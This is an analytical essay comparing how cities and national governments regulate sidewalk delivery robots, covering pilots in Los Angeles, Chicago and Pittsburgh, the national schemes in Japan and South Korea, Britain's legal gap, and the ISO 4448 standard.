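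Butcher reported in *Delivery Robots Halted in the City* that the council voted "to bring back" a moratorium. That wording usually means that staff prepare one for a later meeting, so the vote did less than the headlines suggested. In July, the council declined to adopt an immediate moratorium and voted 3–2 to develop a citywide pilot instead. Staff had recommended a one-year pilot in a limited area, with 25 robots for each of the two operators, according to Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. The detailed rules still needed approval.

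Ardy Kassakhian, who had pushed for a moratorium since the robots first appeared and was mayor by July, voted against the pilot. One of his objections by then was that a city shouldn't discourage people from going out to pick up a meal.

Vancouver approved a pilot, then began to reconsider it before the robots had run for long, if they ran at all. In May 2026 the council backed a six-month trial of Serve's robots downtown and in the Kitsilano neighborhood, due to start that fall, according to Spacing's *Last-Mile Urbanism* (2026). Voters replaced most of that council in the fall. Mike Klassen, who had proposed the pilot, was the only councillor from the former ruling party to keep a seat, according to Chan's *Vancouver City Council's first 11 motions signal a strong change in direction* (2026).

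One of the new council's first motions, Councillor Lucy Maloney's *Restoring Vancouver’s Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City* (2026), would direct staff to rescind work on the pilot. Maloney cites the privatization of public space, barriers to accessibility, and local jobs. She claims a mandate from the election, but the motion also covers building rules, a bike lane and speed limits, so the election result is weak evidence of voters' views on robots.

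The motion was on the agenda for November 18. *Vancouver Council Passes ‘the People’s Audit’* (Hyslop, 2026) reports that the council approved a review of city finances at that meeting, but the outcome of the robot motion is unconfirmed. Even if it passed, it would cancel a trial, which is a weaker step than a by-law prohibition.

Chicago is often wrongly listed among the places that ban delivery robots. Living Streets, for example, describes the robots on its position page as "banned in a large part of Chicago". In early 2026, one section of the city blocked their expansion, as Restaurant Business reported, while the city's pilot continued.

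### Do other obstacles matter more?

Operators and their supporters can point out, very likely correctly, that parked cars, bins and abandoned scooters obstruct sidewalks far more than robots do. A robot about a metre long, moving at 3 miles per hour, occupies any given spot for less than a second, while a badly parked car may block it all night. Tranter concedes that cars and bins already fill many pavements.

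The comparison rebuts the claim that robots are the main problem with sidewalks, but not the argument from scarcity, which gets stronger as other clutter grows. In the example above, people can't get past the robot because the bin is there. A city that took the comparison seriously would remove the bins and parked cars, and could then consider whether it had room for robots.

The argument that a robot occupies any one spot only briefly is better, because it addresses how much space the robot really uses. But it holds only while the robot keeps moving. The Glendale robot with the missing wheel had become a fixed obstacle on a ramp that some people need. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on how often robots stall and how quickly someone retrieves them.

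Ara Najarian, Glendale's mayor at the time of the March vote, instead compared the robots with delivery drivers, who he said typically double-park, block a lane and run across traffic. "These are cute little R2D2s", he said of the robots. In July, Kelly Jones of Serve told the council that 20,000 robot deliveries since January 2025 meant "20,000 fewer car trips".

That figure assumes that every order would otherwise have come by car. Even if that is true, it amounts to fewer than 40 trips a day. Replacing those trips is an answer to Tranter's question about what problem the robots solve, at least in a place where couriers drive, but the figure doesn't measure the effect on the wheelchair user. Maloney made this objection in Asian Pacific Post's *Vancouver’s AI Data Centre Divide Deepens*, where she argued that robots only transfer congestion rather than remove it. A council may decide that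 fewer double-parked cars are worth some crowding on the sidewalk, but most of the people who benefit would not be the ones crowded.

### Safety, familiarity and fees

Najarian also said that the robots stop for pedestrians, go slowly and are "not knocking down disabled people". If that is accurate, people need not fear being knocked down, but a stopped robot can still block their way.

Company executives tend to say that people get used to the robots. Serve's Ali Kashani said in Global News' *Delivery robots could be coming back to Vancouver’s streets* (2026) that visitors to Los Angeles would be most surprised by "how normal this is". Miki Kuusi, the chief executive of Deliveroo, similarly told the British campaign that objections are easy to raise on paper but that on real streets the robots "blend in". These replies mostly don't address the objection. People also get used to cars parked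 on the pavement, and a robot is no less difficult for a blind pedestrian when everyone else has stopped noticing it.

Cities could charge companies for running robots on the sidewalk. They already let cafés put tables there, usually with a permit and a fee, and few people regard that as theft. Some Glendale councillors saw licensing as a source of revenue, and one, Alek Bartrosouf, suggested that the city take a share of the robots' earnings as well as recover its costs. A fee would answer the complaint that companies take public space for nothing, but it would help people who can't get past the robots only if the city spent the money on wider sidewalks and more curb ramps. Living Streets' slogan, that pavements are "not for sale", implies opposition to such an arrangement whatever the fee.

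That slogan commits the charity to a principle that is hard to apply consistently. A courier on foot also uses the sidewalk for private profit, so the objection must be that the robot isn't a person. But a strict people-only rule would also remove cleaning machines and the survey robots that measure curb ramps for the benefit of wheelchair users. Living Streets asks only for the removal of delivery robots. That is a sensible limit, but it means judging each machine by its usefulness, so the facts about benefits and obstruction matter again.

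### Would a ban stop cities from learning?

Klassen and Ignacio Tartavull, Tiny Mile's chief executive, both argued that a city can't find out what robots do if it never allows them on its sidewalks. In his motion, quoted by Daily Hive, Klassen called Vancouver's pilot "a thoughtful and pragmatic approach to testing emerging technology". Tartavull complained after the Toronto vote that the process "didn't include any research".

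The reply doesn't address people who object on principle to private machines on public sidewalks, since no trial result would change their minds. But much of the case for exclusion is factual, and the reply is a good one on questions that a trial could measure, such as how often robots and wheelchairs block each other and whether a white cane detects a robot in time.

A ban in Toronto doesn't prevent anyone from studying robots in Los Angeles, although the findings may not transfer because the cities differ in sidewalk widths, snow and crowds. MacGregor and Young argue that small-scale field observations can't capture the full potential for conflict, and that wider use could turn rare incidents into a regular problem. They want large observational studies and surveys before cities allow the robots widely. The observational studies would need many robots on real streets somewhere, so their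 position is closer to a cautious pilot than to a permanent ban.

Living Streets' fear that the robots will become entrenched is the more serious difficulty, and Glendale offers some evidence on it. Serve could move its robots easily enough, but they had gained political support. By July, Serve could tell the council that it supported 182 local businesses. City staff had surveyed 38 businesses, and the 13 restaurants that used robots rated their usefulness at 7.5 out of 10. Staff presented no matching survey of pedestrians. Several shops that didn't use the robots raised concerns about sidewalk congestion and pedestrian safety, but they had less at stake than the restaurants.

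A pilot run this way gains supporters faster than it gathers evidence about the people it burdens. A city could correct for that by counting, from the first day, how often robots block curb ramps or fail to get past pedestrians, by asking disabled residents as well as restaurants about the robots, and by deciding in advance what result would end the pilot.

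## The view that each city should license robots on its own terms

Glendale's council turned down an immediate moratorium in July 2026 and asked for a pilot, and many other cities have made a similar choice. In these cities, a company needs a permit to run robots on the sidewalk. The city decides how many robots the company may run, where they may go, how fast they may travel and what other conditions apply, and it can withdraw the permit if the company breaks those conditions. People who favor this approach only have to show that a city is better placed than a state or national agency to work out the rules for its own sidewalks, not that they know the right rule for every sidewalk.

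### Why the city

Sidewalks vary, and a robot moving at 5 miles per hour that is barely noticeable on a wide suburban path is alarming outside a theater when the audience comes out. City staff know the conditions on each sidewalk because they repair the paving, place the bus shelters and answer the complaints. A legislature is unlikely to amend a statute because robots cause problems on one block, but a city transport department can quickly close that block to them if its permits allow it.

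Woo, Whittington and Arkin (2018), in *Urban Robotics*, defend local control on engineering grounds. A delivery robot works among curbs, ramps, signals and crowds, and they argue that the design of those surroundings may matter as much to its success as its hardware and software. Local government designs, runs and pays for most of those surroundings. They say that developing a robot that serves the public takes repeated rounds in which a company tries something, the city examines the results, and both adjust. They argue that a state law that takes away the city's authority breaks that cycle and leaves residents, who bear the risk of living with the robots, without a local government that can settle their disputes. They propose that federal agencies supply guidance and expertise, and that states provide a supportive framework and a backstop against serious harm.

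This is a good argument, but it only works if the rounds happen. A city that issues permits and never examines the results gets local rules without the learning that was supposed to justify them. The argument also fits rules that depend on the street, such as where a robot may wait, better than rules that don't, such as how hard it should brake for a toddler.

A permit scheme also makes companies contact a city before they deploy robots there, which matters because cities often don't know the robots have arrived. Kovacic, Marvin and While (2023), in *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology*, interviewed Erica Maybaum, who dealt with the first robots in San Francisco for supervisor Norman Yee's office. She learned of one from a blog article. She then called the public works department, the transport agency, the police and the supervisor for the district where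 the robot was running, and none of them had heard of it. Living Streets has the same complaint about Sheffield.

### Strict and permissive cities around San Francisco Bay

Kovacic and her colleagues interviewed officials and robot companies around the Bay in late 2018. They classify the cities' approaches as prohibitive, permissive or collaborative.

Palo Alto was at the permissive end. Its sidewalks are wider and emptier than San Francisco's, so there was less reason for conflict. When the city revised its rules in 2018, Starship asked for permits lasting more than a year, a larger testing area and a speed limit of 5 miles per hour instead of 2.4. The council agreed to all three requests and in return required operators to carry $2 million to $4 million of insurance and report significant collisions within 24 hours.

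San Francisco considered a ban, then chose permits with much stricter terms. Its 2018 order capped speed at 3 miles per hour, confined testing to certain zones (at first only industrial ones), and required robots to make a warning noise, have a human operator within 30 feet, and give way to pedestrians and bicycles. No company applied at first. Postmates, a delivery company, later obtained a permit, but neither it nor its rivals Marble and Starship kept robots running in the city.

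The attendant requirement was probably the main reason there were no robots on the sidewalks. A company that has to send a person with every robot could just have that person carry the food. So the permit worked much like a ban, although the city had deliberately decided against one. That may have been fine for pedestrians on a crowded street, but the permit failed as a way for the city to learn how robots and people share a sidewalk, because there were no robots to watch.

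San Francisco also tried a collaborative approach. A working group of officials, companies, academics and community organizations met six times and reported in January 2019. It proposed a single office that companies would approach first, and a pilot in which the city would set benchmarks beforehand and decide at the end whether the company could continue. Kovacic and colleagues welcome the attempt but object that the process begins only once a company has a product to sell. Residents can then help decide how robots should behave, but it is late to ask whether their deliveries need robots.

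They also found that new city rules tended to borrow heavily from earlier ones, which reflected the needs of one company and one type of robot. By 2019, permit rules across California were largely based on Starship's robots. This complicates the case for local control, because a small city with no robotics staff will naturally copy a neighbor's ordinance, and the rules it adopts may have little to do with its own streets.

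### What a Los Angeles permit requires

Los Angeles, where Serve alone had more than 500 robots in the spring of 2026, has one of the more detailed schemes. Council members Mike Bonin and Bob Blumenfield proposed it in 2020, in a motion that weighed the robots' health and environmental advantages against lost jobs and "private use and capitalization of the city's public infrastructure" (Paige, *Los Angeles looks to regulate delivery drones and devices*). The city's transportation department, LADOT, wrote the conditions before an ordinance was in force. The short ordinance that followed (City of Los Angeles, 2023) lets the department issue permits and amend its own rules during the pilot.

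The substance is in LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021). A robot may weigh up to 100 pounds and travel at up to 5 miles per hour on sidewalks and crosswalks, or 15 on roads and shoulders. It must display a phone number and a sign in Braille and raised letters, so that a blind person can identify it and report it. (She would have to find the robot and touch it first, which is easier if it has stopped.)

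An operator may base up to 75 robots in each of three neighborhood council areas, and can add three more areas if they score low on the city's equity index. If the same cap applies there, the limit is 450 robots, though the department has discretion to allow more. Serve's count is above that, so either the department has allowed more or the count includes robots based outside the city limits.

**Fees.** A permit costs $10,000 a year for up to 50 robots and $20,000 for any larger fleet. An operator with 500 robots would therefore pay $40 per robot per year, or about 11 cents a day, which is a very low price for using public sidewalks. The department can charge more when a fleet grows. The operator also posts a bond of $100 per robot to cover the cost of removing abandoned machines.

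The rules count a robot as parked if it is inactive for more than an hour, and as "dwelling" if it is idle for an hour or less. Robots may not park on sidewalks or in crosswalks. They may dwell on sidewalks, but not at corners, crosswalks, curb ramps, bus stops or disabled parking zones. So a robot can lawfully wait 55 minutes outside a restaurant for its next order, provided it leaves people room to pass. If a robot breaks down, its operator has two hours to deal with it after the city gives notice. That deadline is reasonable for an operator who has to send a van across Los Angeles, but it is a long wait for someone whose only ramp is blocked.

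The rules don't specify in feet how wide a path robots must leave clear. They forbid robots from moving or stopping in a way that impedes "the regular flow of travel" or reduces the clearance that pedestrians need and the Americans with Disabilities Act requires. An inspector has to work out the width. If the required clearance is the US Access Board's four feet, a typical robot can stop only where the sidewalk is at least six feet wide.

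Neither the rules nor the ordinance explicitly requires robots to yield to pedestrians. The ban on impeding the flow of travel covers some of these cases, but it fits crowds better than single encounters. If a robot on a quiet street doesn't move aside and a woman with a cane steps onto the grass to let it by, it is hard to say that the robot has impeded a "flow".

Other permit schemes do require robots to yield to pedestrians. In Washington, D.C., the D.C. Code's *Operation of a personal delivery device* gives a licensed robot a pedestrian's rights but requires it to yield to "traffic", which US traffic codes usually define to include people on foot. The City of Auburn, near Seattle, treats failing to yield to pedestrians or bicycles as an example of operating dangerously. Los Angeles could add such a clause without a council vote, because its permit terms let the city change any condition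 at its sole discretion. An operator who objects can only give up the permit.

Operators must report the time, distance and route of each robot's deliveries, and any collisions, thefts, vandalism or hacking. They don't have to report how often a robot stopped for a pedestrian, how often it got stuck, or how long it blocked a ramp. A robot could force people off the sidewalk every day without this appearing in the required reports, as long as it touched nobody. Complaints to the city's 311 line might reveal the problem, but only if people call. The department also treats the data on individual robots as confidential and exempt from public records requests, so outside researchers can't easily investigate these problems themselves.

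LADOT intended the program to last one year from the first permit, with the option to extend it. Los Angeles still allowed the robots in September 2025, more than two and a half years after the ordinance took effect. That month, council member Hernandez (2025) wrote in a motion that the city had not reassessed the pilot's outcomes or fees since adopting it. She asked for an assessment that would include effects on pedestrians and disabled access.

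### Chicago's pilot

When Mayor Lori Lightfoot introduced Chicago's delivery robot pilot in July 2022, her transportation commissioner, Gia Biagi, wanted to know whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022) describes a small-scale test under an Emerging Business Permit, which the city uses for businesses that fit no existing license. The permit lasts two years and cannot be renewed. The city's transportation and business departments would run the pilot together, and robots could operate only in zones set by the permit rules.

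Coco got its license in November 2024, according to CBS News, and started running its delivery robots in two wards just west of downtown. By May 2025 its permit was about to expire. McDevitt (2025), in *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*, reported a proposal to extend the "non-renewable" permit by two years and let the robots carry third-party advertising. A city spokesperson said Coco and the city needed more time "to test the viability" of Coco's business.

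That is a different question from Biagi's, because a robot delivery business can be viable and still be a nuisance to everyone else on the sidewalk. The advertising is also a departure, because it lets the company earn money from a robot that is standing still. Thomasen (2020) lists the commercialization of public space among the concerns about robots, and the advertising is a plain example.

Serve arrived in Chicago in September 2025 with a delivery area that covered 14 neighborhoods, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The city had about 100 robots by the spring of 2026, the GRASP Lab reported. Josh Robertson, a Lincoln Park resident whose family had stepped out of a robot's way, started a petition to pause the program until the city released its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. The petition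 had about 2,350 signatures in early December 2025 and more than 4,300 by mid-April 2026, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Make Room for Robots*. Two robots crashed into bus shelters between those dates.

Chicago's aldermen, who each represent one of 50 wards, began to survey their residents. Bill Conway, whose ward had hosted Coco from the start, told Axios that he had received only a handful of questions. But Daniel La Spata wrote in the 1st Ward Newsletter's *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026) that 83.7 percent of respondents strongly disagreed with any expansion of robot deliveries in his ward. He let Coco keep the small area where it already operated and announced that neither company could expand further there.

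Hundreds of people answered, but they were self-selected, so the percentage probably overstates opposition across the ward. It is also unclear what legal power La Spata used. The 2022 announcement puts the two city departments in charge of the zones and doesn't mention a ward veto. The departments and companies were most likely following Chicago's old custom of deferring to aldermen on matters in their wards.

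The episode shows how responsive local control can be. Residents objected, and within weeks a politician they could vote out had stopped the expansion. It also shows that local jurisdictions can be very small. If every alderman decides separately, a company has to deal with up to 50 authorities in one city, and how much protection someone has when she can't get past a robot depends on which side of Wood Street she is on.

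Chicago's pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts, and the council appears not to have voted by early December 2026. At the end of August 2026, a cluster of Coco robots blocked a sidewalk there after what the company called a deployment error, according to 6abc's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Because the pilot expires, the companies in Chicago have to win a vote to stay, while in Los Angeles opponents have to persuade the city to remove the robots. With the same evidence and equally divided councils, the two cities could easily end up with opposite results.

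### What Pittsburgh learned

Pittsburgh ran its pilot mainly to learn. In the second half of 2021 it hosted Kiwibot robots in its Bloomfield neighborhood, with money from the Knight Foundation, a charity that funded similar pilots in Detroit, San José and Miami-Dade County. Streetsblog USA's *Pedestrian delivery robots have a lot of the same challenges as pedestrians* (2022) describes the aim as finding out whether robots could serve local goals without taking more scarce space from people who walk and roll. The University of Oregon's Urbanism Next Center and the consultancy Cityfi worked with all four communities.

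The city wanted to know whether the robots could improve residents' lives, and a city official, Ms. Clark, acknowledged that they might not (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2021). Kiwibot tried delivering meals from a food truck, household items from a pharmacy, and children's books from the public library, according to Cities Today.

The test went badly, at least as a delivery service, with only four real deliveries to customers. The city called the testing "fairly challenging" because of snow, low light and the state of the paving. Chase Klingensmith, a policy analyst in the city's mobility department, told Cities Today that the main finding was that the robots would probably do better in a denser area.

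That finding supports the argument for local control. A robot that does well in one city may fail in another, and Pittsburgh couldn't have learned about its own problems from a Miami report. But the finding mostly concerns where the robots can work. Denser places have more customers close together, but also more pedestrians for the robots to obstruct. Outside researchers watched people meet the robots in Bloomfield, and their study provides more information about yielding than the city's headline result does.

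Pittsburgh also had little power to turn its pilot's findings into rules. The City of Pittsburgh's *Autonomous Technology* says the pilot was meant to prepare "informed local policies" before robots became widespread. But the *Bloomfield Residents PDD One Pager* (2021), a leaflet for people in the test area, says Pennsylvania law prohibited local authorities from regulating the robots. The city could only ban them from places it found hazardous. Miami-Dade has a little more power, but its proposed rules must still comply with Florida's statute.

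### Do pilots answer their own questions?

Unless a city decides in advance what result would count as failure, each side can find support in a pilot's results. None of the three cities seems to have done this publicly. Chicago's 2022 announcement includes no threshold for inconvenience and no method for telling whether a robot had replaced a car trip. Los Angeles listed the data it wanted but named no result that would end the program. In Pittsburgh, Clark described possible answers but didn't say which results would support each one.

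They differ more on publication. Pittsburgh reported its results, and a joint report covered all four communities. Urbanism Next's *Piloting Sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade county, Detroit, and San Jose* lists among its key findings that events and demonstrations are the best way to engage residents. That is useful to a city planning a pilot but doesn't help much in deciding whether to allow robots. In Chicago, Coco and Serve send the city monthly reports, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026). Robertson was still asking the city to release data on safety and accessibility in March 2026, more than a year after the first robots arrived. The business department declined WBEZ's interview request.

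The missing measurement wouldn't be expensive. Suppose a city decides in advance to accept robots only if they make a pedestrian stop or leave the path in at most 2 percent of encounters, and it sends observers to a few representative streets. If the true rate is near that limit, they would need to watch about 750 encounters to estimate it to within one percentage point. On a busy sidewalk, one robot might pass that many people in a few days. The observers would have to include enough narrow streets, and enough people with wheelchairs and canes, because the rate could be high in those cases even if the average is low. The city could publish its methods and data without revealing any customer's address.

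Serious injuries are much harder to study this way because they are rare. Pittsburgh's pilot had 976 runs, counting the simulated ones. Even if nobody was hurt, the true injury rate could still be as high as about one in 325 runs, at the 95 percent confidence level. A city would need about 30,000 deliveries without an injury to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. A city can therefore learn a lot about obstruction from a small pilot, but it needs pooled figures from many cities to learn much about injury.

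### Rules that change at every city line

Operators' objection to differing state laws is even stronger against differing city rules, because there are far more cities than states. Los Angeles, Santa Monica and West Hollywood, for example, each have their own program. Torsten Scholl, co-founder of the robot company Teleretail, told Kovacic and her colleagues that some local sidewalk laws "don't make sense anymore". He recalled officials in Sunnyvale telling him that only children and elderly people could use the sidewalk.

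Cities can reply that their rules differ because their streets differ, and that software makes many of the differences easy to handle. Los Angeles, for instance, planned to publish its no-parking areas and special zones as a data feed that operators' systems can read. A robot that already uses a live map of crowds and snowbanks can also look up a speed limit. It can slow from 5 miles per hour to 3 at a boundary, or avoid a street during school hours, without being rebuilt.

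A company can't, however, change a robot's hardware, such as its weight or signs, each time it crosses into a city with different rules. The operators' objection is therefore strong for rules on weight, width, lights and brakes, which cities have little reason to vary anyway, but weak for rules on speed, hours, fleet size and places to wait, which most depend on local street conditions.

Scholl himself saw an advantage in the patchwork of local laws, because a company that finds a town it likes can get a law passed quickly and start testing there. This worries Kovacic and her colleagues, because companies can avoid a strict city by going to a more permissive one. San Francisco's experience supports their concern, as does a remark they quote from Kiwibot, that it "would have trouble going to market" if rules like San Francisco's became widespread.

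How much a city can demand therefore depends on how much the companies want its customers. Los Angeles can probably insist on a duty to yield, a minimum clear width and public data, because an operator would lose too much by leaving. A small suburb that asked for the same might get no robots. That doesn't matter if the suburb has little interest in them, but if its restaurants want them, it will be under pressure to copy whatever terms a neighboring town has accepted.

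## The view that one national rule or technical standard should decide

People who favor this approach want one law, or one technical standard cited in law, to settle how robots behave on every sidewalk. Without one, a suburb that wants strict permit terms has to worry that the next town will offer looser ones. Under a national rule, a company would have to leave the country to find easier terms. Japan and South Korea both adopted national schemes in 2023. Britain has delivery robots on its sidewalks but no law written for them.

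### The case for one rule

The most practical argument for a national standard is that one laboratory could test a robot once for the whole country. A robot's braking distance and its ability to detect a child don't change from city to city, so if 50 cities each check them, most of the checks are wasted. Small cities also seldom have the staff to do the checks properly.

Pedestrians benefit from uniformity too. Suppose a blind man has learned what a robot's warning sound means and that the machine will back away after it stops. He can use that knowledge in another city only if the robots there behave the same way. A national regulator could also collect incident reports from every operator, which would help with injuries too rare for any single city's pilot to measure.

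A single national rule or standard appeals to operators because it would give them legal certainty. Lightwood, a British transport minister, accepted this point in May 2026, telling Parliament that current law doesn't provide "the certainty businesses need to invest" (*Delivery Services*, 2026).

In *States Should Learn from China on Sidewalk Delivery Robots*, Clemens (2026) argues that the US Congress should set baseline standards for safety and interoperability. Federal motor vehicle safety law does not cover sidewalk robots because they run on pedestrian infrastructure, which leaves a gap in national oversight. Clemens, writing for a think tank that favors faster adoption, offers China as the model. Beijing has a 225-square-kilometer pilot zone, detailed testing standards and subsidized insurance for operators, and robots in one city in Shanxi province deliver about 2,500 orders a day.

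But these city projects show what a well-funded city can do when it takes robots seriously, so they support local control at least as well as they support a national rule. The delivery figures also don't measure how people on those sidewalks fared.

### The two national schemes compared

Japan and South Korea are better tests, because their national governments set the rules. The table is based on a summary from Japan's economy ministry (METI), *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, and two accounts of the Korean changes, The Korea Times' *Robots slowly integrating into everyday life in Korea* (2023) and Shin and Jeong's *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks*.

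| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | April 1, 2023 | October 19 and November 17, 2023 (two laws) |
| Top speed | 6 km/h (under 4 mph) | 5 to 15 km/h (3 to 9 mph), depending on weight |
| Maximum size | 120 cm long, 70 cm wide, 120 cm high | 80 cm wide |
| Maximum weight | None listed | 500 kg (1,102 lb) |
| Priority | Robot must yield to pedestrians | Robot has a pedestrian's status and duties |
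| What the operator needs | To notify the prefecture's public safety commission | A safety certificate and insurance |
| Sanctions | Police may stop or move the robot; the commission may halt it | 30,000 won ($23) fine for breaking pedestrian rules |
| Source | METI | The Korea Times; Shin and Jeong |

### Japan's remotely operated small vehicles

Japan created a new legal category, the "remotely operated small vehicle", and based its size on the electric wheelchairs already used on sidewalks there. An expert panel had planned to discuss raising the speed limit to 10 km/h, according to Jiji Press' *次世代小型車に新ルール 電動スケーターや配送ロボ* (2021), but the final rules kept it at 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace.

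Japan's duty to yield is more useful to pedestrians than the usual American clause. Kagoshima Prefectural Police's circular *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (2023) explains that a robot must give way to a pedestrian it would obstruct. Kentucky's definition instead depends on a risk of collision. On a plain reading, the Japanese rule therefore requires a robot stopped across a narrow sidewalk to get out of a wheelchair user's way.

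The law also requires that a human be able to drive the robot remotely. According to the same circular, the operator must be able to make it go forward, reverse, stop, turn and change speed. A fully automated robot that nobody can steer remotely falls outside the category. The robot may brake and swerve automatically to help the operator. It is less clear how the rule applies to robots that drive themselves nearly all the time while one supervisor watches several, as in the largest American fleets.

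Japan's national rule doesn't require operators to get a permit. The Kagoshima circular explains that trials had shown these robots could safely travel as pedestrians do, so a general ban was unnecessary. But operators must file a notification at least a week before they start, because the person in control isn't beside the machine and the police need to know in advance where that person is and how to reach them. Osaka Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の届出要領について* asks operators to attach proof that the robot has passed a safety review by a body such as the Robot Delivery Association, or other documents on its construction and performance. Manufacturers can also apply for government type approval, but Ishikawa Prefectural Police's *道路交通法の一部を改正する法律の施行に伴う交通警察の運営について* (2023) describes this as optional.

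Each robot must display its notification number, as the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department told the public in *令和５年４月１日から人や物を運ぶロボットが公道を通行します* (2023). It must also carry an emergency stop button that people can easily reach from the front or the back. The button is mainly for the police to use if a robot loses its connection and runs out of control. It cuts the motor at once, which doesn't help somebody whose path the robot is blocking.

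Police first enforce the rules by instructing the remote operator. Osaka Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作者に対する指示の基準* lists the instruction an officer should give for each kind of breach. If a robot crosses the road away from a nearby crosswalk, for instance, the officer tells the operator to use the crosswalk. In urgent cases, the police can stop or move a robot themselves. If the company breaks the law, the commission can order it to keep its robots off the road until it has fixed the problem.

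Japan's definition covers only machines that carry people or goods, so, like most American definitions, it leaves out patrol and cleaning robots. Operators of excluded robots can still run trials on public roads if they get a separate road-use permit from the police.

### South Korea's certified robots

South Korea previously kept robots off its sidewalks. Since late 2023, an outdoor robot with a safety certificate has had the status of a pedestrian, whether it delivers or patrols. The industry ministry designated the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement to certify the robots. Asia Economy's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots* reports that the assessment covers 16 items, including speed control, emergency stopping, obstacle detection and crossing at a crosswalk.

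This is the closest either country comes to testing a robot once for use everywhere. But a certificate describes the robot only as it was on the day of the test, and a later software update can change how it yields. The certificate's reliability therefore depends on the rules for retesting.

Korea's priority rule is also weaker than Japan's, or at least less explicit. The Road Traffic Act, which the National Police Agency (2025) administers, has an article on the obligations of people who operate outdoor robots. Shin and Jeong describe these as duties to operate safely, and neither they nor The Korea Times mentions a separate duty to yield. If a robot has only a pedestrian's status, it has the same priority as the person it meets. The safety duty presumably stops it from pushing through, but doesn't obviously require it to move aside.

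The speed limits are also higher. A 100 kg robot at 15 km/h has about six times the kinetic energy it would have at Japan's limit. Lowering the limit for heavier machines makes sense, because if the heaviest must keep to 5 km/h, a 500 kg robot at its limit has little more than half the energy of a 100 kg robot at 15 km/h. Manufacturers respond to the thresholds. The certification standards treat robots over 100 kg separately, and when Woowa Brothers, which runs the food delivery platform Baemin, launched a new model in August 2026, it had reduced the weight to just below 100 kg. The new robot can reach 15 km/h, according to *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026).

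A fine of 30,000 won is unlikely to worry a company that runs a fleet, but losing a certificate would. The Intelligent Robots Act has an article on revocation (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025).

Legal certainty hasn't produced a large fleet so far. Baemin's service in Seoul's Gangnam District started with four robots in February 2025 and now has more than 20, which together travel over 7,000 km a month. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that the percentage refers to distance travelled. It probably overstates how well the robots perform, because a robot stuck on a ramp for ten minutes adds nothing to the distance. Los Angeles has more than 500 robots from one company alone, under a city permit and with no national rule. The two cities differ in many ways, but the comparison casts some doubt on the view that a patchwork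 of laws is the main thing holding robots back.

Nor has one national scheme settled everything within Korea:

- **Crosswalks:** Hyundai's transport robot gained its certificate in June 2026, but pedestrian crossings remained off-limits to it, according to Shin (2026), in *HyundaiMotor’s Robot Hits the Streets*.
- **Walking robots:** In October, a government committee considered a special exemption so that a company could patrol riverside paths and parks in the city of Cheonan with six four-legged robots, as 방 (2026), in *마음AI, 4족보행 로봇 보행자도로 순찰 규제특례 심의*, reported.
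- **Rival ministries:** The National Assembly is working on more robot bills, but each ministry regulates in its own way, and critics quoted by 이 (2026), in *로봇·피지컬 AI 입법 속도 내는데…안전·책임 기준 '제각각'*, want the rules on certification and liability coordinated.

### Britain without a rule

When a member of the House of Lords asked what law covers sidewalk robots, Lord Hendy, a transport minister, replied in February 2025 that they are "likely to fall within the legal definition of a mechanically propelled vehicle" (Hendy, 2025). Those intended or adapted for use on roads are also motor vehicles, and for this purpose a road includes its sidewalk. He added that the courts would have to decide and that nobody had yet tested the question there.

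If he is right, the operators have a serious problem, because driving a motor vehicle along a sidewalk is generally an offence in Britain. The robots have kept running anyway. The uncertainty also hurts pedestrians, because motor vehicle law was not written to decide who goes first when a machine and a person meet on the sidewalk.

It is also unclear who approved the existing services. Lightwood told Parliament in May 2026 that the government had not been involved in or approved any of them. That is consistent with his July statement about partnership with local authorities only if councils gave the approval, and Bristol's council says it gave none.

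The government plans to fill the gap in two steps. The permanent step is a new "Low-speed Zero Emission Vehicle" category, which could cover sidewalk robots, though campaigners for a ban want them left out. Ministers have promised to create the category only "when parliamentary time allows".

Trials would come first, under the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let ministers set up regulatory sandboxes. These are supervised, time-limited tests in which the government changes or suspends particular legal requirements. According to the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the government identifies the law that stands in the way and legislates for a sandbox, and companies apply to join. They agree the scope and safeguards, run the service with real customers, and hand over evidence. The government can pause or stop a test if risks emerge. If the evidence is good, it can ask Parliament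 to make the change permanent.

In *Delivery Services* (2026), a written answer from July 15, the Department for Transport promised that a key part of the robot trial would be examining its effect on pedestrians, "particularly the most vulnerable groups", and that no permanent rules would take effect without public consultation. The department had been asked what assessment it had already made of the effect on disabled people, and its answer mentioned none. The government was still seeking the powers at that point, and the bill's progress since then is unconfirmed.

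Like the American city pilots, the published steps do not require anyone to decide beforehand what result would count as failure. A company that already runs robots without permission also gains little from applying and agreeing to safeguards, unless it thinks the police or a court might one day treat its fleet as illegal motor vehicles.

### ISO 4448

A technical standard could settle right-of-way rules across borders. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing a series of standards, ISO 4448, on "public-area mobile robots". The series defines these as mobile robots that work among bystanders, such as those used for delivery, inspection, maintenance and surveillance. That definition would cover the patrol and cleaning machines that most delivery statutes leave out.

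The first part of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* series (2024) explains why existing rules for factory and warehouse robots don't carry over to sidewalks. Warehouse workers are trained and know about the machines, while people on a sidewalk are untrained and unprotected, and most of them aren't paying attention to the robot.

National standards bodies send experts to the committee on intelligent transport systems that prepares the series. The committee's working group on "mobility integration" is responsible for Part 1, which ISO published in August 2024, when the other parts were still under development. Part 1 is a technical report, so it offers information but sets no requirements. It outlines the planned parts, including one on a journey data recorder, which could help establish afterwards whether a robot had yielded.

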